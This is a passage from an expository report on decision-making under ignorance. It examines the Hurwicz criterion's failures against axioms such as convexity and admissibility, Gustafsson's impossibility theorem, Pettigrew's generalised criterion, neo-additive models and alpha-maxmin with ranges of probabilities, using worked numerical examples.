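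Could a better rule satisfy both column linearity and column duplication? Not without giving up something else. According to Maskin's restatement of Milnor, the Laplace rule is the only one that combines column linearity with a complete ranking, independence from added acts, relabelling and strict dominance, and the Laplace rule fails column duplication. The conflict takes only a few steps to derive, writing ~ for "equally good":

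1. By relabelling, (1, 0) ~ (0, 1). Splitting the second state gives (1, 0, 0) ~ (0, 1, 1).
2. By relabelling, (1, 0, 0) ~ (0, 1, 0). So (0, 1, 1) ~ (0, 1, 0).
3. Subtracting 1 from both acts in the second state gives (0, 0, 1) ~ (0, 0, 0). A gain in one state is worth nothing.
4. By relabelling and column linearity, the same holds for a gain in each of the other states, whatever the act yields elsewhere. Adding the gains one at a time gives (1, 1, 1) ~ (0, 0, 0), which violates strict dominance.

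A critic who rejects the Hurwicz rule for failing column linearity must either let the ranking depend on how someone divides up the states or give up one of the other axioms.

### Convexity

A coin toss between two acts is itself an act, and in each state it yields the average of their utilities. Convexity says that if two acts are equally good, the toss must be at least as good as either. Luce and Raiffa use this example, shown here with α = 3/4:

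| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Hurwicz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/8 |

A's score comes from State 2 and B's from State 1. The coin toss spreads the gain over both states, so its best outcome is only half as good as A's or B's.

At any other index, the two acts each score α and the toss scores α/2, so the toss is worse whenever α is above 0. The violation cannot occur when α = 0. The toss yields the average of the two acts' utilities in each state, so its worst outcome can't be lower than the average of their worst outcomes. Maximin (α = 0) is therefore the only version of the rule that satisfies convexity.

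This argument extends to any continuous rule that depends only on the best and worst outcomes. Maskin reproduces the three acts that Milnor used to prove it. With a worst outcome of 0 and a best outcome of 8, they are (0, 0, 8), (0, 8, 0) and the toss between them, (0, 4, 4). The first two are equally good by relabelling, so convexity makes the toss at least as good as either. Lowering the best outcome from 8 to 4 therefore doesn't make an act worse. Repeating the argument lowers it to 2, then 1, and so on towards 0. By continuity, the best outcome has no effect on the ranking.

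According to Luce and Raiffa, Hurwicz would reply that he does not much mind returning to maximin, but that convexity is not basic enough to be an axiom. He would accept convexity if it followed from more basic axioms. He would argue that a coin toss between A and B can itself produce a psychological response. An optimist likes A because of what happens in State 2 and B because of what happens in State 1. Until the coin lands, the optimist has less reason to look forward to either outcome.

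Critics answer that this shows only that the optimist is thinking wishfully, and Luce and Raiffa agree. The optimist's valuations support this view. The optimist values the toss at 3/8 before the coin lands but will value the result at 3/4 whichever way it lands. The first value may be lower because the toss is a duller prospect, but the optimist already knows that the second value will replace it.

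The failure may matter little in practice, because a chooser who can simply take A or B has no need to toss a coin. Luce and Raiffa quote the statistician Herman Chernoff, who thought the need for randomisation came from oversimplified statements of a problem. But when someone else randomises, such as an official drawing lots between two plans, a Hurwicz chooser could rate the draw below either plan and pay to avoid it.

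### Admissibility and the outcomes in between

Another example from Luce and Raiffa has a hundred states. The first act yields 0 in the first state and 1 in the other ninety-nine, while the second yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the rest. Both have a best outcome of 1 and a worst outcome of 0, so both score α. Critics find this tie absurd, because the first act succeeds in ninety-nine states and the second in only one.

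Luce and Raiffa defend Hurwicz with the reasoning behind column duplication. Each act has the same payoff in all ninety-nine states, so a completely ignorant chooser can merge them into one. The acts then yield (0, 1) and (1, 0), and indifference looks reasonable. This defence succeeds if the chooser is completely ignorant, but if the states were a hundred numbered balls in an urn, most people would feel they knew enough to reject indifference.

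This defence does not help with admissibility, the requirement that an act be preferred to another if it is better in some state and worse in none. The acts (0, 1, 10) and (0, 9, 10) both score 10α, so they tie at every index, although the second is 8 better in the middle state and equal in the other two. A chooser can see that the second is better without comparing the likelihoods of any states, as long as they think the middle state might occur. Complete ignorance gives no reason to rule that state out.

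The problem is worse when acts are ways of using evidence. Suppes mentions a case that Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak used to show that both the Hurwicz and the minimax regret rules can give counterintuitive results. In it, someone sees an odd number of tosses of a coin with unknown bias and then bets on another toss.

A version with three observed tosses shows how this can happen for the Hurwicz rule. One strategy is to bet on the side that came up more often. Another is to bet on the side that came up first and ignore the other two tosses. Let the states be the possible biases, and let a strategy's utility in each state be its chance of winning. If the coin always lands on the same side, both strategies are certain to win. If it is fair, both win half the time, and neither does worse than that at any bias. Both therefore score α + (1 − α)/2.

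At every other bias, the first strategy is better. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first strategy wins about 61% of the time and the second wins 58%. Under the Hurwicz rule, the bettor has no reason to look at the second and third tosses.

### Gustafsson's theorem

Luce and Raiffa thought it trivial to make the Hurwicz rule satisfy admissibility. The chooser could delete every inadmissible act before applying the rule. Gustafsson proves that the difficulty goes deeper. No rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

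- Column duplication, which he calls State-Individuation Invariance.
- Admissibility, which he calls the Strong Principle of Statewise Dominance.
- Pairwise symmetry: if two acts are the only ones available and differ only in that the outcomes of two states are swapped, they are equally good.
- Expansion consistency: adding an act does not change how the existing acts compare.
- Transitivity.

The proof goes through four choices, which Gustafsson calls Situations Three to Six. It uses the acts in this table. The last two states start out as a single state.

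| Act | State 1 | State 2′ | State 2″ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

- **Situation Three.** There are two states and two acts, with A yielding (2, 1) and B yielding (1, 2). By pairwise symmetry, A and B are equally good.
- **Situation Four.** State 2 splits into 2′ and 2″, so A yields (2, 1, 1) and B yields (1, 2, 2). By column duplication, they are still equally good.
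- **Situation Five.** Act C becomes available, which completes the table. By expansion consistency, A and B are still equally good.
- **Situation Six.** Only B and C are available. Swapping the first and last outcomes of B gives C, so by pairwise symmetry they are equally good. By expansion consistency, they are also equally good in Situation Five.

In Situation Five, then, A is as good as B and B is as good as C, so by transitivity A is as good as C. But C is better than A in State 2′ and equal to it in the other two states, so admissibility requires the chooser to prefer C to A.

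The Hurwicz rule gives all three acts a score of 1 + α, so every step of the proof holds for it and it breaks admissibility. If the rule were amended to delete inadmissible acts first, it would remove A from Situation Five and leave B and C tied. A would then tie with B when C is absent but rank below B when C is present, so the amended rule would break expansion consistency.

Other rules break different conditions. According to Gustafsson, maximin breaks admissibility, and minimax regret breaks both admissibility and expansion consistency. Leximin, which compares the worst outcomes, then the second worst and so on, breaks column duplication. The protective criterion, another relative of maximin, breaks transitivity.

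Maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule all satisfy pairwise symmetry. Gustafsson uses this to answer the suspicion that the requirement tacitly treats the states as equally probable and so favours the Laplace rule from the start. These rules treat two states alike when an act's outcomes merely trade places between them, without assigning equal probabilities in general.

Gustafsson uses the theorem to defend the Laplace rule. Critics object that what the rule recommends depends on an arbitrary division of the world into states. He answers that every rule that satisfies the other four conditions also depends on such a division, so the objection rules out all the plausible rivals too.

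The Hurwicz rule satisfies column duplication, meaning that its scores stay the same however finely someone divides the states. Given symmetry, expansion consistency and transitivity, this property forces the tie between A and C. Satisfying column duplication may therefore be a flaw in the rule, although it looked like a main advantage over Laplace.

Richard Pettigrew notes in an update to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* that he arrived at similar points independently. He worked from Hurwicz's original axioms, which Hurwicz credited to an earlier Cowles paper by Chernoff. Gustafsson took his axioms from Binmore, who had taken them from Milnor.

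A chooser who drops column duplication needs a non-arbitrary way to count states. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible act has different outcomes in them, where outcomes count as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. He says "possible" rather than "available" because otherwise adding an act could change the list of states, and with it the ranking of the old acts. He concedes that this would probably produce an enormous number of states, since for almost any way of splitting a state, one can imagine a bet that pays differently on each part.

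### Schwarz's response

Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, points out that philosophers have disputed many of the theorem's conditions. Some argue that a risk-averse person may violate admissibility, or that a polite person may violate expansion consistency. A polite guest, for example, might take an apple from a full bowl but leave the last one. Schwarz answers by considering an agent who cares only about immediate pleasure. This agent has no reason to violate any condition because of risk or manners, but the theorem still applies.

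Schwarz draws a broader conclusion than Gustafsson. He doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign even vague probabilities, and he thinks studying decisions under ignorance is useful because it shows why: "All rules for decision-making under ignorance are terrible."

His example against maximin is a bet about a discarded plastic bag in a park. Someone offers you a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron inscribed with certain letters in green ink, in which case you pay a penny. Maximin requires you to refuse. With money as utility, the Hurwicz rule requires you to accept unless your index is almost 0, as it does in Luce and Raiffa's similar gamble.

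But the Hurwicz rule gives a bad result for the same bag if the terms are reversed. Suppose you win £3,001 if the bag contains the tetrahedron and lose £1,000 if it does not. With α = 0.25, the bet scores 0.25 and refusing it scores 0, so under the rule you should take a bet that you will almost certainly lose. A defender would say that the rule does not apply, because you know enough about litter to think the tetrahedron very unlikely. That is a fair answer, but a defender who gives it concedes much of Schwarz's case, because it is hard to name a case of complete ignorance if even an unopened bag is not one.

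Schwarz agrees that the theorem does not show that every rule is unacceptable, since giving up column duplication may be harmless, but he suspects that Gustafsson's way of counting states would be harmful. Suppose you have seen a thousand ravens, all black, and can bet £1 on the next one being black or on its not being black. There are many more ways to be some other colour than to be black, and Gustafsson's principle counts them as separate states, so the Laplace rule would favour the bet against black. Schwarz adds that the number of states is probably infinite, so it is unclear whether the rule gives any answer. The Hurwicz rule does slightly better because it scores both bets at α, but it is also strange to be indifferent between them after seeing a thousand black ravens.

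Schwarz prefers a proposal, based on work by the philosopher Roger White, that gives two states equal probability if and only if the evidence is neutral between them. He thinks this version of the Laplace rule might work. But he does not consider it a rule for ignorance, because a chooser who follows it first forms degrees of belief and then acts on them.

A theorem in Luce and Raiffa gives some support to the idea that good rules use probabilities. Its axioms include Rubin's axiom, convexity, admissibility and a form of independence from added acts, and none refers to ignorance. If a rule satisfies all the axioms, there is a probability distribution over the states such that the rule selects only acts with the highest expected utility. The distribution stays the same when new acts become available. Adding the relabelling requirement makes all the states equally probable, which gives the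 Laplace rule.

Someone who wants to decide without probabilities must reject at least one axiom on that list, and the Hurwicz rule at any index above 0 breaks three of them. A chooser who values security for its own sake has some reason to reject Rubin's axiom, and an optimist can at least dispute convexity. But neither attitude justifies indifference between (0, 1, 10) and (0, 9, 10).

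## Can the rule be repaired to count the outcomes in between?

The Hurwicz rule's disregard for middle outcomes does more damage when it produces a firm preference than when it produces a tie. Gaspars-Wieloch (2013), in *Modifications of the Hurwicz's decision rule*, describes an investor choosing between three projects. Their profits, in millions of dollars, depend on which of five scenarios occurs:

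| Project | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P2 | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| P3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

If profit measures utility, P1 scores 1 + 9α and P2 scores 1 + 8.5α. P1 therefore beats P2 at every index above 0, although P2 earns 8.5 million more in four of the five scenarios. Even a pessimistic investor with α = 0.2 should choose P1 under the rule, since the three scores are then 2.8, 2.7 and 2.6.

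### Deleting dominated acts

The smallest repair, which Luce and Raiffa mentioned, keeps the scores but bans dominated acts, meaning those ranked below another available act by the admissibility condition. Pettigrew's *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2021) considers adding this ban to both maximin and the Hurwicz rule. With the ban, (0, 9, 10) is chosen over (0, 1, 10).

The chooser can delete dominated acts before applying the rule, or apply the rule first and use dominance to break ties. Both methods give the same result when the number of acts is finite. A dominating act's best and worst outcomes are at least as good as those of the act it dominates, so its score is at least as high. Deleting dominated acts therefore never lowers the top score, and it affects the choice only by removing some of the acts that tie for first place.

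The filter therefore has no effect when one act has the highest score outright. P1 is better than P2 in Scenario 1, so P2 does not dominate it, and the investor still chooses P1. In one version of a more extreme pair from Pettigrew, the first act yields (1, 1.01, 1000.01) and the second yields (0.99, 999.99, 1000). The first act's worst and best outcomes are each 0.01 higher than the second's, so it scores higher at every index, although it is almost 999 worse in the second state.

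The filter also makes the rule discontinuous. A chooser who uses it prefers (0, 9, 10) to (0, 1, 10). But if the second act's best outcome rises from 10 to 10.01, neither act dominates the other, and the preference reverses at every index above 0. The filter also breaks expansion consistency, by Gustafsson's theorem.

A defender of the original rule could merge the scenarios across which neither project's payoff changes, as Luce and Raiffa did in the case of the hundred states. The projects then yield (10, 1) and (1, 9.5), and P1 looks sensible. Anyone who still thinks P2 is better must either give up column duplication or have a view about how likely the scenarios are.

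### A weight for every rank

Pettigrew gives up column duplication. Under his generalised Hurwicz criterion, the chooser sorts an act's utilities from worst to best, u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and assigns each rank a weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The act's score is

G(a) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

With weights of 0.5 on the worst outcome, 0.2 on the middle one and 0.3 on the best, (0, 1, 10) scores 3.2 and (0, 9, 10) scores 4.8. Weights of 0.7, 0 and 0.3 reproduce the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.3, and equal weights give the Laplace rule. If every weight is positive, an improvement in any state raises the score, so the criterion satisfies admissibility.

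Small weights on the intermediate outcomes can change a choice. In Pettigrew's pair, the second act ranks higher if the middle weight exceeds about one in 100,000. P2 ranks above P1 if the three middle weights together exceed one seventeenth of the weight on the best outcome.

The formula itself is older. Ronald Yager introduced it in 1988 for combining several criteria into one score, under the name "ordered weighted averages".

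Pettigrew derives the criterion from axioms close to Milnor's. He keeps transitivity, dominance, relabelling and forms of continuity and linearity, and adds an axiom about sums: if a ~ b and a′ ~ b′, then a + a′ ~ b + b′. Here a + a′ is the act whose utility in each state is the sum of the utilities of a and a′. The axiom applies only when the acts order the states in the same way. For example, it doesn't apply if one act is better in rain than in sunshine and another is better in sunshine than in rain.

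Without that restriction, the axiom would force the weights to be equal. Relabelling the states gives (0, 1) ~ (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to both sides would then give (1, 1) ~ (2, 0), which holds only if the best outcome has a weight of ½. But a cautious chooser may prefer (1, 1) because its two gains fall in different states, so it guarantees a gain in either state. The restriction allows that preference. Pettigrew's earlier post, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*, states the axiom without the restriction, so the version in the book is the one to use.

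Given the axioms, a few judgements about simple acts determine a score for every act. Suppose there are three states and the chooser judges (0, 0, 1) to be as good as a certain 0.3, and (0, 1, 1) to be as good as a certain 0.5. The weight on the best outcome is then 0.3, the weight on the middle one is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the weight on the worst is the remaining 0.5. The act (0, 9, 10) is the sum of (0, 9, 9) and (0, 0, 1). By linearity, (0, 9, 9) is worth 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the sum is worth 4.5 + 0.3 = 4.8, as before.

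The repaired rule can reverse its ranking of two acts when someone splits a state into two with identical outcomes. With two states, (12, 0) beats (0, 10) at any positive weight on the best outcome. Splitting the second state turns the acts into (12, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 10). With the weights above, they score 3.6 and 5, so the second act now ranks higher.

Pettigrew accepts this drawback. Like Gustafsson, he would rather give up column duplication than admissibility or symmetry. He argues that (u, v, v) has a best, a second-best and a worst case, while (u, v) has only a best and a worst, and that a risk-sensitive chooser might care about the difference. This is not very convincing when the extra case differs from an existing one only in a detail the chooser does not care about. Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, counts the failure of column duplication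 as an objection to the criterion.

Schwarz also asks why Pettigrew's axioms should support this criterion over a rival that satisfies the same conditions. Under the rival, the chooser treats all states as equally probable and applies a function r, which converts the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome into a decision weight. For a fixed list of states, the two are the same rule when all the weights are positive, so the axioms cannot separate them. With three states, weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 on the worst, middle and best outcomes correspond to r(⅓) = 0.3 and r(⅔) = 0.5. The generalised criterion is therefore the Laplace rule with an attitude to risk added, which is awkward for someone who turned to Hurwicz to avoid equal probabilities.

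The function r does help with another problem, which is that each number of states requires its own list of weights. With n states, the chooser has n − 1 weights to choose freely, but a single function supplies the weights for every n. If r(p) = p², for instance, the weights from worst to best are ¾ and ¼ for two states, and 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 for three. The chooser must then justify an entire function instead of a single index.

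The weights allow a lot of freedom. Pettigrew designed the criterion for choosing initial degrees of belief before any evidence arrives, with accuracy as the measure of utility. In a review that shares the book's title, Babic (2025) notes that for any initial degrees of belief, some set of weights permits them.

Even so, the weights cannot represent every reasonable attitude. Schwarz describes someone who prefers a gamble with outcomes of $10,000 and $900,000 to one with outcomes of −$10,000 and $1 million, because they do not want to risk a loss. When no loss is possible, the same person prefers a gamble with outcomes of $8,000 and $20,000 to one with outcomes of $10,000 and $12,000. If dollars measure utility, the first preference requires a weight below 1/6 on the best outcome, but the second requires a weight above 1/5. A defender could answer that a loss hurts more than its dollar value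 suggests and that the utilities should reflect this. Each gamble has only two outcomes, so the example is equally a problem for the original rule, and adding weights for middle ranks does not solve it.

Gaspars-Wieloch's own repair needs only one index. The chooser averages a group of an act's best outcomes and a group of its worst, then applies the Hurwicz weights to the two averages. The groups are larger for moderate choosers than for extreme ones. With five scenarios and α = 0.4, each group contains two outcomes. P2 then ranks first with 6.95, followed by P3 with 3.8 and P1 with 2.8, whereas the original rule puts P1 first. The weights from worst to best are effectively 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. Because the middle outcome has no weight, this version also violates admissibility. A second version lets the chooser specify which payoffs count as good or bad, which again adds numbers to justify.

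### Mixing in probabilities

A chooser who has some idea of the probabilities, but does not fully trust them, can count the middle outcomes without counting states. The economists Alain Chateauneuf, Jürgen Eichberger and Simon Grant proposed a model for this case, which they published in 2007. An earlier version is Chateauneuf, Grant and Eichberger (2003), *Choice under Uncertainty with the Best and Worst in Mind*. If E[u] is an act's expected utility, its score is

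V(a) = (1 − δ)E[u] + δ[αM + (1 − α)m]

where δ, from 0 to 1, measures how far the chooser distrusts the probabilities. With δ = 0 this is expected utility, and with δ = 1 it is the Hurwicz rule. Suppose the chooser's best guess is that three states are equally likely. With δ = 0.4 and α = 0.3, (0, 1, 10) scores 3.4 and (0, 9, 10) scores 5.

Splitting a state divides its probability between the parts and leaves E[u], M and m unchanged, so the model satisfies column duplication. It also satisfies admissibility if δ is below 1 and every state has a positive probability. Gustafsson's theorem does not rule the model out because the model violates symmetry, as expected utility with fixed probabilities does. Without symmetry, however, it is no longer a rule for complete ignorance.

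Some of the old problems remain in a milder form. When the states are equally likely and both δ and α are above 0, a coin toss between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) still scores δα/2 below either act, so the model violates convexity. Under the pure Hurwicz rule, the gap is α/2.

Chateauneuf and colleagues wanted to explain why people buy lottery tickets but also refuse small risks of a large loss. If the best outcome has probability p, its total weight in the model is (1 − δ)p + δα. This exceeds p whenever p is below α, so an unlikely prize makes a gamble more attractive than its probability alone would. The worst outcome likewise gets more weight than its probability if that probability is below 1 − α. The experiments that Chateauneuf and colleagues cite found this pattern, which supports the model as a description of how people choose but does not show that people ought to choose this way.

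The extra weight on the worst outcome does not shrink with its probability. If the worst outcome has probability p, its weight is (1 − δ)p + δ(1 − α), which approaches δ(1 − α) as p approaches 0. Consider a venture that yields −1,000 if it fails and 100 otherwise, for a chooser with δ = 0.1 and α = 0.3:

| Probability of failure | Expected utility | Weight on failure | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
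| 1 in 100 | 89 | 0.079 | 13.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.9 | 0.071 | 22.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.999 | 0.070 | 23.0 |
| Impossible | 100 | 0 | 100 |

This chooser would take a certain 50 over the venture if the venture had any chance of failing. Reducing that chance from one in a thousand to one in a million adds only 1 to the venture's score, while eliminating the remaining risk adds 77.

It therefore matters a great deal which events the chooser treats as impossible, because the rule excludes only those. An event can have probability zero and still count as possible. Chateauneuf and colleagues give the example of a number drawn evenly from an interval. Each exact number has probability zero, but an extreme outcome attached to one of them can still receive the extra weight.

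There is a reasonable case for a minimum weight, because the model behind an estimate of one in a million may have missed something. *Worst-case expected utility* (2015) develops a special case of the theory in which a worst-case assumption is a way of coping with unforeseen contingencies. But this argument supports a large δ for a speculative estimate and a small one for an estimate based on long experience, while the formula uses a single δ for every act and event in the problem.

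One might expect δ to fall as evidence accumulates. Under a standard updating rule, it rises instead. Eichberger, Grant and Lefort (2009), in *Neo-additive capacities and updating*, connect the model to a consistency requirement. If an act is as good as a certain x once the chooser learns that event E has occurred, then beforehand, an act that yields the same outcomes in E and x otherwise must also be as good as a certain x. They show that this requirement leads to a slightly broader family of models, together with a particular way of updating. Applied to the formula above, this leaves α unchanged and replaces δ with

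δ / (δ + (1 − δ)P(E))

where P(E) is the probability that the chooser initially gave to the evidence. Any exact record of ten tosses of a fair coin has a probability of 1 in 1,024. A chooser who starts with δ = 0.1 and sees such a record ends up with δ at about 0.99, so their choices now follow the Hurwicz rule almost entirely.

Any long, detailed record was improbable in advance, so almost any large body of data has this effect. Zimper (2012), in *The emergence of "fifty-fifty" probability judgments through Bayesian updating under ambiguity*, finds that as independent observations accumulate, a chooser who updates this way learns an event's true probability only when the model reduces to ordinary probability. A chooser could avoid the problem by updating only the probabilities and setting δ afresh by judgement, but would then need a separate account of how much distrust the evidence warrants.

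Chateauneuf and colleagues also show that the model can represent distrust as a set of probability distributions instead of a number added to a single distribution. The score V(a) is then a weighted average of the act's highest and lowest expected utilities over that set, which is a case of α-maxmin.

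## How does the index work with a range of probabilities?

Most people who face an uncertain choice know something about the probabilities without knowing them exactly. They might be sure that an event has between a 10% and a 50% chance of happening, but have no idea where in that range the true probability lies. α-maxmin extends the Hurwicz rule to this situation. The chooser works out the highest and lowest expected utility an act could have for probabilities in that range, and takes a weighted average of the two.

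### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg published the standard illustration in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. If someone draws one ball, the chance of red is 1/3, but the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of yellow is 2/3 minus the chance of black.

A set of priors contains every probability distribution that the chooser cannot rule out. For the urn, these are all the distributions that give red a probability of 1/3. The sixty black and yellow balls allow only 61 mixtures, but theorists usually include the probabilities in between as well. This does not change the highest or lowest expected utility of any act.

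The α-maxmin score of an act a is

V(a) = α × (highest expected utility of a over the set) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected utility of a over the set)

For bets that yield 1 if they win and 0 if they lose, an act's expected utility is just its chance of winning:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Score | Score at α = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 2α/3 | 1/6 |
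| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 + 2α/3 | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. No single distribution can explain both preferences, because the first suggests that red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite, since yellow wins in both bets. α-maxmin produces both preferences at any index below 1/2, and the opposite pair at any index above it.

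### Between ignorance and a single distribution

If the set contains only one distribution, an act's highest and lowest expected utilities are equal, and α-maxmin becomes expected utility theory. If the set contains every distribution, one of them gives a probability of 1 to the act's worst state and another to its best. The act's lowest and highest expected utilities are then the utilities of its worst and best outcomes, so α-maxmin becomes the Hurwicz rule. Pittarelli (2013), in *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities*, thinks it reasonable to require that any rule for the cases in between agree with well-justified rules at these two limits.

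In his example, 70% of the objects in a container are black and the rest white, while 60% are spheres and the rest cylinders. The chooser does not know how many objects have each combination, and must guess the colour and shape of an object drawn at random. The chance of a white sphere could be anything from 0 to 0.3, and the chance of a black cylinder anything from 0.1 to 0.4. Guessing "white sphere" yields 540 if correct and −50 if not, while guessing "black cylinder" yields 10 or −1.

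| Guess | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White sphere | −50 | 127 |
| Black cylinder | 0.1 | 3.4 |

The switching value α* is calculated as before, with expected utilities in place of outcomes. The guesses differ by 50.1 at the low end and 123.6 at the high end, so α* is 50.1/173.7, or about 0.29. A chooser who knew nothing about the container would compare the raw outcomes, and α* would be 49/579, or about 0.08. The percentages make the gamble less attractive because they cap the chance of a white sphere at 0.3. Someone with an index of 0.2 would therefore gamble when ignorant of the percentages and play safe after learning them.

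Partial knowledge also keeps middle outcomes from being ignored, provided that every distribution in the set gives every state a positive probability. Suppose there are three states and the chooser is sure only that each has a probability of at least 0.1. An act with utilities (0, 1, 10) then has an expected utility between 1.1 and 8.1, and an act with utilities (0, 9, 10) has one between 1.9 and 8.9. The second act scores 0.8 more at every value of the index, whereas the two acts tie under the Hurwicz rule because their best and worst outcomes are the same.

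The chooser still ignores every distribution between the most and the least favourable, but this is less serious than ignoring middle outcomes. If one act has a higher expected utility than another under every distribution in the set, its highest and lowest expected utilities both exceed the other act's, so the chooser prefers it at any index.

### From Hurwicz to α-maxmin

Pittarelli traces the extension to a suggestion Hurwicz made in 1951. Later work began with the pessimistic case, α-maxmin with α = 0, which is to choose the act with the highest minimum expected utility. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed this rule in 1979, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler provided axioms for it in 1989.

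Two of their axioms matter most here, certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Under certainty-independence, mixing two acts with the same certain outcome, in the same proportions, does not change how they compare. Uncertainty aversion is essentially the convexity requirement from earlier in this report. In Ellsberg's urn, a fair coin toss between betting on black and betting on yellow wins with probability 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. Either bet alone is worth 2α/3, so anyone with an index below 1/2 prefers the toss because it hedges between the two bets.

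Together with some standard conditions, these axioms imply that the chooser maximises the lowest expected utility over a set of priors, and that the choices determine this set uniquely. The pessimistic model is therefore easy to work with, but it can be too cautious, for the same reason as ordinary maximin.

In 2004 Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci dropped only uncertainty aversion from Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. This allowed for optimism, but it also raised the new question of whether choices can reveal the index and the set of priors separately.

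### What is a bet worth?

Take an event E whose probability lies between l and u, and a bet that yields 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. The bet's expected utility ranges from l to u, so its score is

π(E) = αu + (1 − α)l

A bet against E wins with a probability between 1 − u and 1 − l, so its score is α(1 − l) + (1 − α)(1 − u).

Suppose the probability of E lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and α is 0.25. The bet on E scores 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. The bet against E wins with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, so it scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. The chooser values the bet on E as if E had a probability of 0.2, and the bet against E as if E had a probability of 0.6 of not happening.

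These effective probabilities add up to 0.8 instead of 1. In general, the sum is 1 − (1 − 2α)(u − l), so the shortfall grows with the width of the range and with the chooser's pessimism. When the index is above 1/2, the sum exceeds 1.

The same weights apply to every act that depends only on whether E happens. E gets a weight of 0.2 if it is the better case and 0.4 if it is the worse case, since the other case then gets 0.6. Under complete ignorance, these weights would be 0.25 and 0.75. The weight on a state therefore still depends on whether the state is good or bad for the act, which caused the trouble with column linearity, but it varies much less.

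Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, uses the same formula for events that a chooser has not managed to measure. His example is a blind anthropologist from Mars at a roulette table. She has learned to give "low" and "high" a probability of 1/2 each, but has no probabilities for "odd" and "even". The event "low and odd" could then have any probability from 0 to 1/2. A bet on it is worth α/2 to her, and a bet against it is worth (1 + α)/2. Binmore argues that only α = 1/2 is rational in his framework, and with that α the two bets are worth 1 in total.

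### The same choices from a different index

A pure pessimist, with α = 0, might think that the probability of E lies between 0.2 and 0.4. This person values a bet on E at its lowest chance of winning, 0.2, and a bet against E at 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. The chooser with an index of 0.25 and a range from 0.1 to 0.5 assigns the same values to these bets. The two people will make the same choice between any two acts that depend on E.

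They are not the only two who agree. To produce the values 0.2 and 0.6, a range must be centred on 0.3 and have a width of 0.2/(1 − 2α):

| Index | Range for the probability of E |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.175 to 0.425 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0 to 0.6 |

Every index from 0 to 1/3 fits this person's choices, as long as the range widens to match. An index above 1/3 would require a negative probability at the bottom of the range. The choices alone therefore show that this person leans towards pessimism, but they don't distinguish extreme pessimism about a narrow range from milder pessimism about a wide one.

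The problem also appears in Ellsberg's urn. In a numerical case adapted from *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), someone who values the bet on black at 1/6 may have an index of 0.25 and allow for any number of black balls from 0 to 60, or may be a pure pessimist who is sure that there are between 15 and 45.

Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, show exactly when two pairs of index and set are interchangeable. Leaving aside an index of exactly 1/2 and sets with a single distribution, both indices must lie on the same side of 1/2, and the set paired with the index closer to 1/2 must be an expansion of the other. An expansion extends the line from each distribution in the set through every other by a fixed proportion of the distance between them. In the example the proportion is one half, so the line from 0.4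 to 0.2 continues to 0.1, and the line from 0.2 to 0.4 continues to 0.5.

The interchangeable pairs also show that an index above 0 is compatible with convexity. Under complete ignorance with three states, only maximin satisfies convexity. But someone with α = 0.25 and a probability range from 0.1 to 0.5 makes exactly the same choices as someone who uses maximin with a narrower range, and so also satisfies convexity.

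One reason to care about a difference that does not affect the choice is that people want to carry the index from one decision to another. If a new event has a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, a bet on it is worth 0.3 to someone with an index of 0 and 0.45 to someone with an index of 0.25. In Luce and Raiffa's method, a chooser makes one judgement about a simple gamble and reads off the index, which requires knowing the range. A chooser who feels that a bet on E is worth 0.2 cannot work out their index without the range for E.

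The original Hurwicz rule mostly escapes this problem. With three or more states and an index other than 1/2, a short argument recovers the index from choices:

1. Under the rule, a bet on any one state and a bet against it are both worth α.
2. Suppose another index β, with a set that gives a state a probability between l and u, produced the same values. The bets on and against the state are equally good only if u = 1 − l. Both are then worth l + β(1 − 2l).
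3. This value must equal α for every state, so l is the same for every state.
4. Some distribution in the set gives one state a probability of 1 − l, which leaves l for all the others together. But each of them needs at least l, so l must be 0.
5. The range is therefore 0 to 1, and β equals α.

With only two states, the argument fails at step 4 because there is just one other state. A Hurwicz chooser with α = 0.25 then makes the same choices as a maximiner whose probability for each state ranges from 0.25 to 0.75.

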